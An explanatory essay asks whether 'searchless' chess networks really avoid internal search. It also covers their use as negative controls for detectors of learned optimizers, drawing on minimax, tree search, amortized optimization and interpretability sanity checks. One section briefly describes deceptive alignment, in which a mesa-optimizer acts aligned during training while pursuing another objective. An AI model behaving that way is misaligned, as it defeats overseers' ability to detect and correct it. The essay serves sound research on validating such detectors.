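# Networks that play like planners without searching, as negative controls for detectors of learned optimizers

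## Search, distilled policies and learned optimizers

A chess engine chooses its moves by search. It generates positions that could follow from the current one, scores them, and compares the scores before it plays. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose many adjustable numbers, called parameters, are set by an automatic training procedure. Some neural networks play strong chess without an engine, computing a move from the current position in a single run through the arithmetic, called a forward pass.

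Some AI safety researchers worry that training might produce a network that runs its own search, for ends nobody gave it. Anyone building a test for this needs cases where the test should find nothing, and a network that plays like an engine that searches, without doing so itself, seems an obvious candidate. Such networks are usually called "searchless", but whether they really do not search is less clear than the name suggests.

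### How an engine searches

Classical chess programs combine a search function, which plays out moves and replies, with an evaluation function, which gives a position a number without playing any further. The program cannot follow every line to checkmate, so it stops at some depth and evaluates the position it has reached. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this division of labour to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing.

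A very small tree is enough to show the procedure. White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The program scores the resulting positions from White's side, so that high numbers are good for White. After A the scores are 3 and 6. Black will pick the reply that leaves White worse off, so A is worth 3. The program turns to B and finds that Black's first reply leads to a 2. It can stop there. Black could always choose that reply, so B is worth 2 at most, and A already guarantees 3. The fourth position might be a forced win for White and it would make no difference. In symbols:

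max( min(3, 6), min(2, ?) ) = 3

The program plays A. Its principal variation, the best line for both sides, is A followed by the reply that leads to 3. Minimax alternates between taking the maximum and the minimum, and alpha-beta pruning skips positions that cannot change the result.

Pruning matters because game trees grow quickly. With w moves per turn and a depth of d turns, plain minimax must score w^d end positions, which is a million for ten moves and six turns. Plaat shows that any method that guarantees the correct value must examine at least w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1 of them, or 1,999 in this example. Alpha-beta comes close to that minimum when it tries the best moves first, and it can then search about twice as deep as plain minimax for the same amount of work.

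The evaluation function can be simple or elaborate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the evaluation function of Stockfish, the champion engine of 2016, as a weighted sum of hand-designed features such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Stockfish 16 instead evaluates positions with a specialized neural network built for speed, according to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). So we can't tell whether a system searches just because it contains a neural network.

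### Tree search guided by a network

AlphaZero, introduced by Silver and colleagues, uses a neural network to guide its search. The network, with parameters θ, takes a position s and returns (p, v) = f_θ(s). The policy p is a vector that gives each move a probability, and the value v is a number that estimates the expected result of the game. Monte Carlo tree search then builds a tree one simulated line at a time, going deeper where the network's output looks promising.

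Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, spell out the steps for MuZero, a successor that learns a model of the game instead of receiving the rules. For every move a from a position s the tree stores a visit count N(s,a), an average value Q(s,a) and the network's prior probability P(s,a). Each simulation starts at the present position and repeatedly takes the move with the largest

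Q(s,a) + P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)) · C

where the sum runs over all moves b from s. The factor C starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly as visits pile up. The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has neglected.

Suppose sixteen simulations have passed through a position with two moves. The first move has fifteen visits, an average value of 0.50 and a prior of 0.7; the second has one visit, an average of 0.40 and a prior of 0.3. The first scores 0.50 + 0.7 × 4/16 × 1.25, or about 0.72. The second scores 0.40 + 0.3 × 4/2 × 1.25 = 1.15. The next simulation therefore tries the second move, although its average is lower. That move's bonus shrinks with every visit, so the search won't keep choosing it if it goes on doing badly.

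When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the program adds it, calls the network once, and stores the move probabilities as priors. Then it carries the network's value v back up the path. At each move along the path, Q becomes (N·Q + v)/(N + 1), and N goes up by one. AlphaZero ran 800 such simulations per move during training, and the visit counts at the top of the tree determined the move.

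Silver and colleagues point out that minimax carries the largest evaluation errors up to the root, whereas AlphaZero's search averages evaluations over many positions, so errors tend to cancel. AlphaZero's search is also far more selective. It examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second, while Stockfish, which uses minimax, examined 70 million. Both programs still search, because they generate future positions, score them and compare them before moving.

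The search has a further use, as a source of training targets. AlphaZero's network learns from games that the program plays against itself, by reducing the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the final result of the game, π is the distribution of visits that the search produced over hundreds of simulations, and the last term keeps the parameters small. The middle term moves the network's immediate prediction p towards π. Training one system to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation, and in this sense AlphaZero continually distills its own search into its policy.

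### Three places where search can sit

The claim that a chess network "does not search" is therefore ambiguous, because search can happen in three places. The teacher that produced the training data may have searched. A program around the network may search during play, which is explicit search. Or the network's activations, the intermediate numbers of a forward pass, may generate and compare options, which would be internal search.

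The word "searchless" means only that no program around the network searches, which leaves open what the network computes between input and output. Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer, the kind of network that also underlies language models, learned from positions that Stockfish 16 had scored by searching, and it plays without explicit search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) study the internal computation of Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero, by examining its policy network without the surrounding tree search. They look for look-ahead, meaning the use of information about specific future moves in choosing the present one. Look-ahead is a weaker property than search, because a network could follow a single line forward without comparing it with any other.

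Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero did well on Atari video games even when it picked moves from its policy network alone, and they suggest that the raw policy had learned "to internalise the benefits of search". Remarks like this do not show that a network searches internally, because it may have learned to pick the good moves that search finds without learning the search procedure.

Even the boundary of explicit search is slightly unclear. Ruoss and colleagues trained one version of their network to name the best move, another to score each legal move, and a third to score positions. To play with the third, a small outside program has to try every legal move, run the network on each resulting position, and compare the scores. They count this as searchless too, although strictly speaking it is a search one move deep.

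### Direct and amortized optimization

The contrast between an engine and a distilled network exists well outside games. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, starts from a family of problems of the form

y⋆(x) ∈ argmin_y f(y; x)

where x is the instance at hand, y a candidate answer, and f a cost; argmin_y means the y that makes the cost smallest. In chess x would be the position, y a move, and f the negative of the move's worth. Direct optimization takes one x and solves this problem for it when it arises. Minimax and Monte Carlo tree search are both direct in this sense, though with a limited budget they only approximate the best answer.

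Amortized optimization instead fits a function ŷ_θ once, over many instances drawn from some distribution p(x):

θ⋆ ∈ argmin_θ E_{x∼p(x)} ‖ŷ_θ(x) − y⋆(x)‖²

(E stands for the average over instances.) Afterwards it computes ŷ_θ⋆(x) for each new x, and the procedure does no further optimization over y. The squared-distance loss requires solved examples. Minimizing the average cost itself, E f(ŷ_θ(x); x), requires none, as *Meta Optimal Transport* (2022) makes explicit. Distilling a chess engine uses solved examples, and the engine's labels stand in for y⋆. Because Ruoss and colleagues sort scores into bins and treat moves as categories, they use a classification loss instead of the squared distance.

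The term comes from accounting, where to amortize a cost is to spread it out. Using the learned function can be much faster than solving each problem from scratch. In one of Amos's examples, from a network that models images of handwritten digits, the learned function handles a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. Amos also distinguishes fully amortized models, which don't use f after training, from semi-amortized ones, which do, typically in several rounds.

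According to *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay written at the AI company Conjecture, a direct optimizer can improve its answer to a hard instance by spending more computation on it, while an amortized optimizer depends on how well its learned function generalizes from its training instances. Many systems combine the two. In AlphaGo, the forerunner of AlphaZero, for example, a learned policy and value function guide the tree search.

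The definition of amortization describes how people fit and use a function, so a function fitted this way, such as ŷ_θ, could still compute its answers by an internal search. The essay describes a learned optimizer as a direct optimizer that has formed somewhere within an amortized function. It also notes that search typically needs loops and branching, while a forward pass has a fixed length, no loops and no easy way to branch. This is a reason to expect any internal search to be shallow, but it doesn't rule one out.

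### What makes a system an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on "some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system meets this condition depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what it achieves. How sharply the definition separates optimizers from other systems is disputed.

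Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but runs no optimization algorithm. The optimizer was the person who searched through possible designs and found one that works. An image classifier is also, in general, a product of optimization that does not itself optimize. A distilled chess network was likewise optimized by a training procedure, using labels from an engine that was itself optimizing. This origin does not show that the network optimizes anything, nor does it rule that out. Hubinger and colleagues cite TreeQN, a game-playing network whose designers built a tree search into its computation, and see no reason in principle why training could not produce something similar unaided.

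"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training procedure the base optimizer and the criterion it optimizes for the base objective. A trained network that is itself an optimizer is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word that the paper translates as "below", the counterpart of "meta"), and the criterion it searches by is its mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to yield good performance in training.

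Suppose an agent learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red, and it earns a reward for reaching a door. The objective "reach something red" earns the same reward as "reach a door", so training does not favor either one. Suppose the agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. If it searches for routes to red things, it will find them efficiently. This is worse than ordinary failure on unfamiliar data, where a system gets confused, because the agent is still competent but pursues the wrong objective.

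This leads Hubinger and colleagues to worry that optimization might arise in a system where no one intended it, and that when it does arise it might have the wrong objective. In the extreme case, which they call deceptive alignment, a capable mesa-optimizer behaves during training as though it had the intended objective when it does not. In 2019 they judged that existing systems produced no dangerous mesa-optimizers. They also said they did not know whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goal-directed behaviour.

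### Detectors, measurements and controls

If the danger lies in the algorithm, somebody has to find out which algorithm a network runs. An optimizer detector is any test whose output people read as evidence that a network contains a learned optimizer. Some detectors use behaviour alone, and playing strength is then the first thing to measure. Chess players express it as an Elo rating. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A, with a draw counting half, is

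E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. The expected score depends only on the difference between ratings, and ratings from separate pools of players do not share a scale. Ruoss and colleagues therefore warn against directly comparing the ratings from their tournament with those from the chess site Lichess.

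Other detectors examine a network's internal activations. A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity, such as a move still two turns away, from those activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there in readable form, but not whether the network uses it. Activation patching tests whether it does. Jenner and colleagues run the network on a position, then run it again on the same position with one activation replaced by its value from a slightly altered board, and measure how far the odds of the correct move fall. A large fall means that the output depended on the information in that activation. If the two boards differ too much, activations change all over the network and the result provides no specific evidence about look-ahead.

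Any of these methods can mislead. Laboratory scientists guard against this by running a test on a negative control, a case known to lack the property in question, where a sound test must come out negative. For example, a blood test that reacts to plain salt water is unreliable, however many patients it diagnoses correctly. The negative control for an optimizer detector would have to be a network that is known not to search.

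## Why an optimizer detector needs a control that plays well without search

Suppose a research group builds ten networks that search internally, runs its detector on them, and gets ten positive results. This is evidence of the detector's sensitivity, the share of learned optimizers that it flags. It is not evidence of specificity, the share of other networks that it correctly does not flag, because a program that flagged every network would also get ten positive results.

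The obvious repair is to add networks that do not search. The easiest to obtain are untrained networks, whose parameters are still random, and networks that play badly, but these also differ from the ten in how well they play. A test that flags any network whose moves regularly lead to won positions would flag none of these, but it would flag every strong player, including those that don't search. A probe that looks for an accurate estimate of who is winning would make the same mistake, because a network trained to reproduce an engine's scores has to compute such an estimate whether or not it searches.

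Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is what a perfect method of inferring goals from actions would recover. Arguably every system has a behavioural objective, even if, as with a brick, it is only to do exactly what the system does. A strong chess network that doesn't search and an engine that does presumably both have a behavioural objective much like winning at chess, so a test that recovers this objective cannot distinguish them.

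The control therefore has to match the planner's skill but use a different mechanism. If the detector flags such a network, competence is enough to cause an alarm. If it does not, competence alone cannot explain the alarms on the planted optimizers. Distilled chess networks are appealing controls for this reason, provided they really do not search.

### How false alarms swamp true ones

The figures in this illustration are invented. An auditor has 1,000 strong networks, of which 20 contain learned search, and a detector with 90% sensitivity. It flags 18 of the 20. If it also flags 5% of the other 980, that makes 49 false alarms, and 18 of the 67 alarms are correct, or about 27%. If instead it flags 60% of the 980, there are 588 false alarms, and 18 of 606 are correct, or about 3%. In symbols, with sensitivity s, false-alarm rate f, and a share p of networks that search:

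share of alarms that are correct = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

A network picked at random from the 1,000 has a 2% chance of containing learned search. If the detector flags it, the chance rises to 3% at the higher false-alarm rate.

The same detector could have both false positive rates. Its developers might measure 5% on random networks and report it honestly, but the auditor, whose networks all play well, would get the 60% rate. Tests on planted optimizers would not have revealed this problem to either of them.

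The result also depends on how rare learned search is, which nobody knows. If half of the networks searched, 60% of the alarms would be correct even at the higher false-alarm rate. A developer who tests on equal numbers of positives and controls will therefore see a much higher share of correct alarms than the auditor does.

### Tools that find something in random networks

Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, have run into this problem before. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. They replaced a trained classifier's parameters with random values, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputed the maps. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed the same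 however many layers the researchers randomized, so they could not have depended on what the classifier had learned. These unchanged maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained model, and a picture of a bird with its outline highlighted looks like a good explanation whatever the classifier is doing.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. To rate a feature, a language model describes the text that activates it, then uses the description to judge whether the right words are marked in further examples. The researchers compared trained Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters,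 with versions whose parameters they had randomized.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomized versions overlapped. Scores fell to about chance when the trained model received fresh noise in place of each word, so the measure does respond to something, possibly structure already in the text that random layers largely preserve. The standard scores did not capture a difference in the features themselves. Features in random networks tended to respond to one word or a handful, while those in trained networks became less tied to single words in the later layers.

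Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. With those parts frozen at random values, it did nearly as well as a fully trained one, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's behaviour. They also made artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, some common and most rare. By the usual measure, three of four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in these activations, but a check against the known features showed that they had recovered only 7–9% of them.

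*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects many such cases. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" brain activity because they did not correct for the number of tests they ran. The paper uses "dead salmon" to mean any full analysis that produces an explanation from a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

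One of its experiments used probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, a language model. The probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer. Yet at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random parameters. The comparison uses a simple formula. If T is the score on the network of interest, and T_1, …, T_B are the scores on B control networks, then

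p = (1 + number of controls with T_b ≥ T) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 controls reaches T, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The same formula would work for an optimizer detector with strong searchless networks as the controls. A single control would provide only weak evidence, because p cannot fall below 0.5 when B = 1.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison with random networks "a low bar", and it may be even easier to pass in chess. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. So a tool can pass the random-network check in chess and still respond only to chess knowledge.

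### Holding the suspected cause fixed

A better control keeps the suspected confounder in place and removes only the property of interest. Adebayo and colleagues did this in a second test by shuffling the training labels and training a network until it got more than 95% of them right. The network had learned no real relation between images and labels, so it could only guess on new images. Some methods still produced saliency maps for it that looked plausible enough to fool an analyst.

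Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a control to test probes. A probe that predicts parts of speech from a language model's activations may be using information encoded in them, or it may have learned during its own training which words are nouns. To distinguish these cases, Hewitt and Liang assigned every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag at every occurrence. The activations should not encode arbitrary tags, so a probe should do well on this control task only by memorizing them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

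A linear probe on activations from the language model ELMo scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because it learned random tags almost as well as real ones. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

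Researchers now design such controls around the confounder they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well merely by recognizing a state's position in the chain. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For an optimizer detector, the corresponding confounder is playing strength, because the detector could do well merely by recognizing networks that play well.

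Controls can be wrong. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the parameter-randomization test depend on the images used. Guided BackProp passed as well as plain gradients on images specially built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the control task for parts of speech, questioning the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on the random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way. Both disputes are about whether the control differs from the real case in the intended way and in no other. With planted optimizers, an obvious possible difference is one introduced by the planting itself.

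### Traces left by planting

Researchers usually give a network a chosen property by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small, specialized dataset. They call the result a model organism, by analogy with laboratory animals. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) studied 33 model organisms built from seven language models. Some had learned false facts, for instance about baking cakes. Others gave bad medical advice, expressed a love of cats, or played a game in which they had to keep a word secret.

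The researchers ran each fine-tuned network and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated text, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens (words or pieces of words). When they added this difference back into the fine-tuned network's activations, it produced text much like its fine-tuning data. They then asked an agent built on GPT-5 to use these results to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. With five further prompts to the networks, the agent identified the broad purpose for 91% of the model organisms. An agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with fifty prompts. Ordinary chat training, which uses broad data, left little or no trace.

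The probable cause is overfitting. All the fine-tuning examples share a theme, so a network can reduce its error by encoding that theme all the time. When the researchers removed the difference from the activations, predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse, and in two of three models predictions on ordinary text improved. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, but in some cases it also weakened the implanted facts, most clearly in the small Llama model.

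None of these networks contained a planted optimizer, and the traces revealed the subject of the fine-tuning rather than any algorithm. Such traces could still spoil a validation. Suppose the positives are fine-tuned networks that search, and the negatives are the same networks before fine-tuning. A detector could separate the two groups perfectly by picking up only the fine-tuning. It would then miss a learned optimizer that arose in ordinary training, which is the case that matters, so the confound can reduce sensitivity as well as specificity.

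Controls therefore need to start from the same network as the positives and get the same amount of further training, on data that has the same subject and format but doesn't plant search. If the positives train on mazes and the controls on poetry, a detector can still tell them apart by topic. Mixing in ordinary data helps but can't replace matched controls, because it may weaken the planted search along with the traces left by the further training. A published chess transformer is a poor control for a fine-tuned language model, however well it plays, because the two differ in both starting network and training.

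### When false alarms are cheap

A safety team might reply that it prefers false alarms to misses, because a false alarm takes some researchers' time, while an undetected optimizer with the wrong objective could do great harm. We can use the invented figures to see when this argument holds. Suppose a follow-up examination settles whether a network searches. Let C be the loss from doing the examination and M the loss from missing an optimizer, in the same units. Examining the network is worthwhile if the probability that it searches, times M, exceeds C.

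At the 60% false-alarm rate, about one alarm in 34 is correct, so following up alarms is worthwhile if M is more than 34 times C. The detector raises no alarm for 394 networks, but 2 of those, or one in 197, search. If M is more than 197 times C, the team should examine all 394 as well, so the detector affects what the team should do only when M is between 34 and 197 times C. At the 5% false-alarm rate, the range is from about 4 to about 467 times C.

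Anyone who thinks a miss would be catastrophic will probably put M far above either range, and should then examine every network. If the team is too small for that, it can still use the detector to choose which networks to examine. Suppose it has time for 67 examinations. With the 5% detector, it can follow up every alarm, and it finds 18 of the 20 optimizers. With the 60% detector, it can follow up only 67 of the 606 alarms, and it can expect to find about two. Examining 67 networks picked at random would find 1.3 on average.

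A high false-alarm rate is tolerable in a first screening if a more reliable second test can be run on every alarm. It is not tolerable if the second test responds to the same thing as the first, because it will then repeat the false alarms, or if an alarm by itself delays a release or leads to retraining. In the extreme case, a detector that flags every capable network misses no optimizers but is useless, because playing strength is easier to measure directly.

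Strict controls can also rule out correct findings. In the self-published study *What Survives Control Calibration?*, Uyar tested a rule that accepted an explanation of a network only if it beat matched controls and met other conditions. The rule rejected even the correct explanation of an artificial system that Uyar had built, because that explanation only tied with the controls. Developers who adjust a detector until it no longer flags strong searchless networks should therefore check that it still detects the planted optimizers.

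## Three views of the line between heuristics and search

Adjusting a detector until it stops flagging strong searchless networks makes sense only if those networks are true negatives. Researchers disagree about whether they are, and experiments alone can't settle the question, because part of the disagreement is about what should count as search. Some think that learned heuristics, the rules of thumb that usually pick a good move, differ in kind from search. Others think that heuristics and search lie on a continuum. Still others think that search is the wrong thing to look for, because a system can pursue a goal competently without it.

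### A difference in kind

Beren Millidge, who wrote *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* at Conjecture, asks what direct and amortized optimizers would do with unlimited computing power. A direct optimizer would find the best answer to the problem in front of it. An amortized optimizer would find the best possible prediction of what the answer would look like, given its training data. With x for the problem, y for a candidate answer, f for the cost and D for the training data, the two limits are

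argmin_y f(y; x)  and  p(y | x, D)

An engine with unlimited time would play perfect chess, but a network of unlimited size trained on a mediocre engine's scores would learn to reproduce those scores, including their mistakes.

Millidge's own example is a proposal by some alignment researchers to ask a future language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to align AI. The training data include no such book, but they do include speculation about what one might contain. A better model of the data will therefore imitate that speculation better. It could produce the real solution only by generalizing wrongly, and Millidge expects more capable models to do that less often.

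The two kinds of optimizer also need different resources. A chess program with Monte Carlo tree search needs only the rules and a lot of computation, while an amortized player has to learn from millions of games. Extra computation deepens the tree search, whereas it helps the amortized player fit the data more closely, with returns that Millidge expects to follow a power law. For instance, if the error shrank in proportion to C^(−0.1), where C is training computation and the exponent is invented, halving the error would take 2^10 = 1,024 times as much computation.

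Millidge argues that a direct optimizer with enough computation can behave in ways arbitrarily far from anything it did before, while an amortized optimizer tends to stay close to its past behaviour because it can only generalize from its training data. He therefore thinks that amortized systems are less likely to gain capabilities suddenly and are probably safer overall, although he is "highly uncertain" what form advanced AI will take. He guesses that it will be a mostly amortized hybrid. He describes people the same way, as acting from habit on familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and they have the energy.

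A commenter on the essay suggested comparing the two in a setting where a separate network, called a reward model, scores a language model's answers. In rejection sampling, the language model writes many answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score, which is direct optimization. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train the language model until its first answer tends to score well, which is roughly amortization. Optimizing hard against an imperfect score eventually makes the answers worse, and the commenter noted that this follows curves of different mathematical form in the two cases. The distinction therefore has measurable consequences, at least on familiar inputs. However, the curves compare two procedures and don't show what the trained model computes inside a forward pass.

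The LessWrong user p.b. draws a similar line inside chess networks. In comments on a post about the work of Jenner and colleagues, p.b. argued that a network can store patterns several moves long, and that recognizing such a pattern is different from looking ahead. For example, White might sacrifice a knight on g6 to check a black king in the corner on h8. If a black pawn takes the knight, the h-file opens in front of the king and a white rook gives checkmate from h4. A network could learn that this knight move is often good when the king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers the king's escape square, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file.

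At first the network sometimes suggests the sacrifice when it doesn't work. With more training it learns the exceptions. A black bishop on d2 could drop back to h6 and block the check, and a black knight on g2 would guard h4, the square the rook needs. The network now picks the right move in all these positions, and information about h4 affects its choice even though that square matters only on White's next move. But it has never played the line through. On p.b.'s account, it has become increasingly specialized in one type of position. Look-ahead, by contrast, is a general procedure built on two simpler skills, predicting moves and evaluating positions, and it would find the blocking bishop even if no such block had appeared in training.

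This matters in unfamiliar positions. The number of possible combinations grows so fast with length that almost every long one is new, so p.b. thinks a system that relies on stored patterns will not find them. It also affects how much a network must store. A pattern recognizer improves by storing more knowledge, whereas a search procedure can do without most of it. If training pushed a network from pattern recognition to search, p.b. would expect a turning point after which the network discards much of its stored knowledge. Small networks trained on toy tasks sometimes make such a change, but p.b. doubts that Leela's network has, and p.b.'s later experiment with composed puzzles did not much change that opinion.

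A thought experiment by p.b. describes a way to distinguish lookahead from pattern recognition. A chess network is trained with two outputs, one for the best move and one for whether the position contains a forced checkmate. Every example of one tactical motif is removed from the checkmate data but left in the move data, so the network still learns to play the right moves. If it looks ahead, it can follow those moves to the final position, recognize the mate, and report it. If it only recognizes patterns, the checkmate output should fail, because nothing in training connected this motif with a forced mate. p.b. expects the output to fail.

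If p.b. is right about a given network, that network is a true negative, and a search detector should not flag it. Millidge's distinction supports a weaker conclusion, because he allows that training an amortized function might create a direct optimizer inside it. He cites findings that language models can solve linear regression problems from examples in their input, possibly by improving an answer internally, step by step. He also separates optimizers that fit into one forward pass from those that might span several, for instance by writing notes in the output and reading them back. A chess network that runs once per move has no scratchpad, so it is a simpler case than a language model, but its single pass still needs to be checked for an optimizer.

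Some readers thought the essay claimed too much for amortization. One objected that any behaviour can be described as modelling a distribution, so the description does not make a system safe, and that the essay wrongly treated the way current networks generalize as a permanent property of learned functions. Another doubted that anyone knows what architecture a direct optimizer requires, since the space of possible feed-forward networks (networks without loops) is very large. A third pointed out that a developer with unlimited computing power could also generate unlimited training data. That data would include the strange solutions a direct optimizer finds, and the amortized system would learn to reproduce them.

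### A difference of degree

Erik Jenner, replying to p.b., could not find a sharp boundary between patterns and look-ahead, because a mechanism can become more general in small steps. A network might learn from one example that a bishop can block a rook's checkmate on h4. It might then fail when the rook is on h3, or it might handle every rook on that file, rook checkmates anywhere on the board, checkmates by a bishop, or a rook that traps a queen instead of a king. Jenner put Leela's network somewhere in the middle, partly because some components his team studied seemed to do the same job across a wide range of positions.

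He imagines the spectrum running from a literal lookup table to brute-force tree search without heuristics. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that belongs at the lookup-table end. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When a tester types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. The machine would pass for a human just by looking up replies. Block used the example to argue that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence, because how a system produces the behaviour also matters. Nobody could build his machine, because there are far too many conversations to store.

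A small game can illustrate the range between pure lookup and pure search. The game lasts six turns with ten moves available at each, no two lines of play lead to the same position, and the rules determine the result at the end. At one end of the range, a program stores the best move for every position, and at the other, a program stores nothing and searches to the end of the game. Programs in between store the exact values of positions at certain turns and search only until they reach a stored value or the end of the game.

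| Most turns searched | Entries stored | Most positions compared for one move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111,111 | 0 |
| 1 | 111,110 | 10 |
| 2 | 10,100 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 6 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

If all seven programs break ties in the same way, they play identical moves. Stored knowledge falls as search grows, and no row marks a clear change from one kind of program to another. Jenner raised this objection to p.b.'s turning point, arguing that a program starts storing less as soon as it moves away from the lookup table.

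But the program in the first row is also the only one that never compares anything. Someone can therefore accept that the amount of search varies smoothly and still insist that no search differs in kind from a little. We can tell the example programs apart because the code contains a loop with a stated depth, but a trained network has no such label. Its parameters cannot hold a table of all chess positions and its layers cannot carry out a brute-force search, so it cannot be at either end of the spectrum. Whatever it does instead may be hard to classify as depth zero or depth one.

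Jenner eventually said that he knew of no experiment on which he and p.b. would clearly predict different results. In p.b.'s checkmate experiment, he expected the network to recognize the mate anyway if the missing motif were very narrow. He was unsure about a broad motif, such as every mate on the back rank, and thought much would depend on how much computation the two outputs shared. They had also discussed retraining Leela on helpmates, puzzles in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. A general look-ahead procedure should adapt to these quickly, while learned patterns for beating an opponent should help little. Jenner expected retraining to be faster than training from scratch, but mainly for reasons closer to pattern recognition.

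The way self-play systems learn is another reason to doubt a clean line between heuristics and search. AlphaZero distills its search into its network, searches again with the improved network, and repeats the cycle. Researchers call this expert iteration because the search acts as an expert for the network to copy. Each round amortizes a search that already uses what the network learned in earlier rounds.

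The effect is easiest to see in an idealized version. Let V_0 be an initial evaluation function, and let S_d V stand for the values that minimax obtains by searching d turns ahead and applying V there. If the network learns these values exactly in each round, then

V_1 = S_d V_0,  V_2 = S_d V_1 = S_2d V_0,  and after k rounds  V_k = S_kd V_0

Five rounds of searching two turns ahead therefore give the same values as one search ten turns ahead. With ten moves per turn, the ten-turn search has ten billion end positions, and the network returns the result in a single forward pass. The equality doesn't hold in practice, because real networks copy search results imperfectly and AlphaZero's search has no fixed depth. Still, a network's output from one forward pass can contain the results of a lot of search.

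A forward pass takes the same number of steps after the fifth round of expert iteration as after the first. Each round increases the amount of search used to produce the values the network stores, but a lookup table could store those values too. We therefore can't conclude that the network itself searches more after each round, or infer from the depth of its judgement that it searches at all. To show that it searches to some degree, we need an argument about what happens inside the forward pass.

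One view comes from *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a training programme for alignment researchers. Its example is a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move, who probably doesn't search a tree of variations but relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower calculation. According to the post, learned optimization in current networks probably looks much like this, a stack of heuristics that uses pieces of search procedures without carrying out any of them cleanly.

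The reasons are mostly about space. Monte Carlo tree search repeats one operation many times, but each layer of a standard transformer has its own parameters and runs once, so the network would have to learn a separate copy of the operation for every repetition. If each layer carried out one simulation, matching the 800 that AlphaZero used for every move in training would take 800 layers. In a network with fewer layers, heuristics that cover most cases are probably a better use of the space. Different layers might still propose, narrow down and evaluate options, since later layers can use the output of earlier ones.

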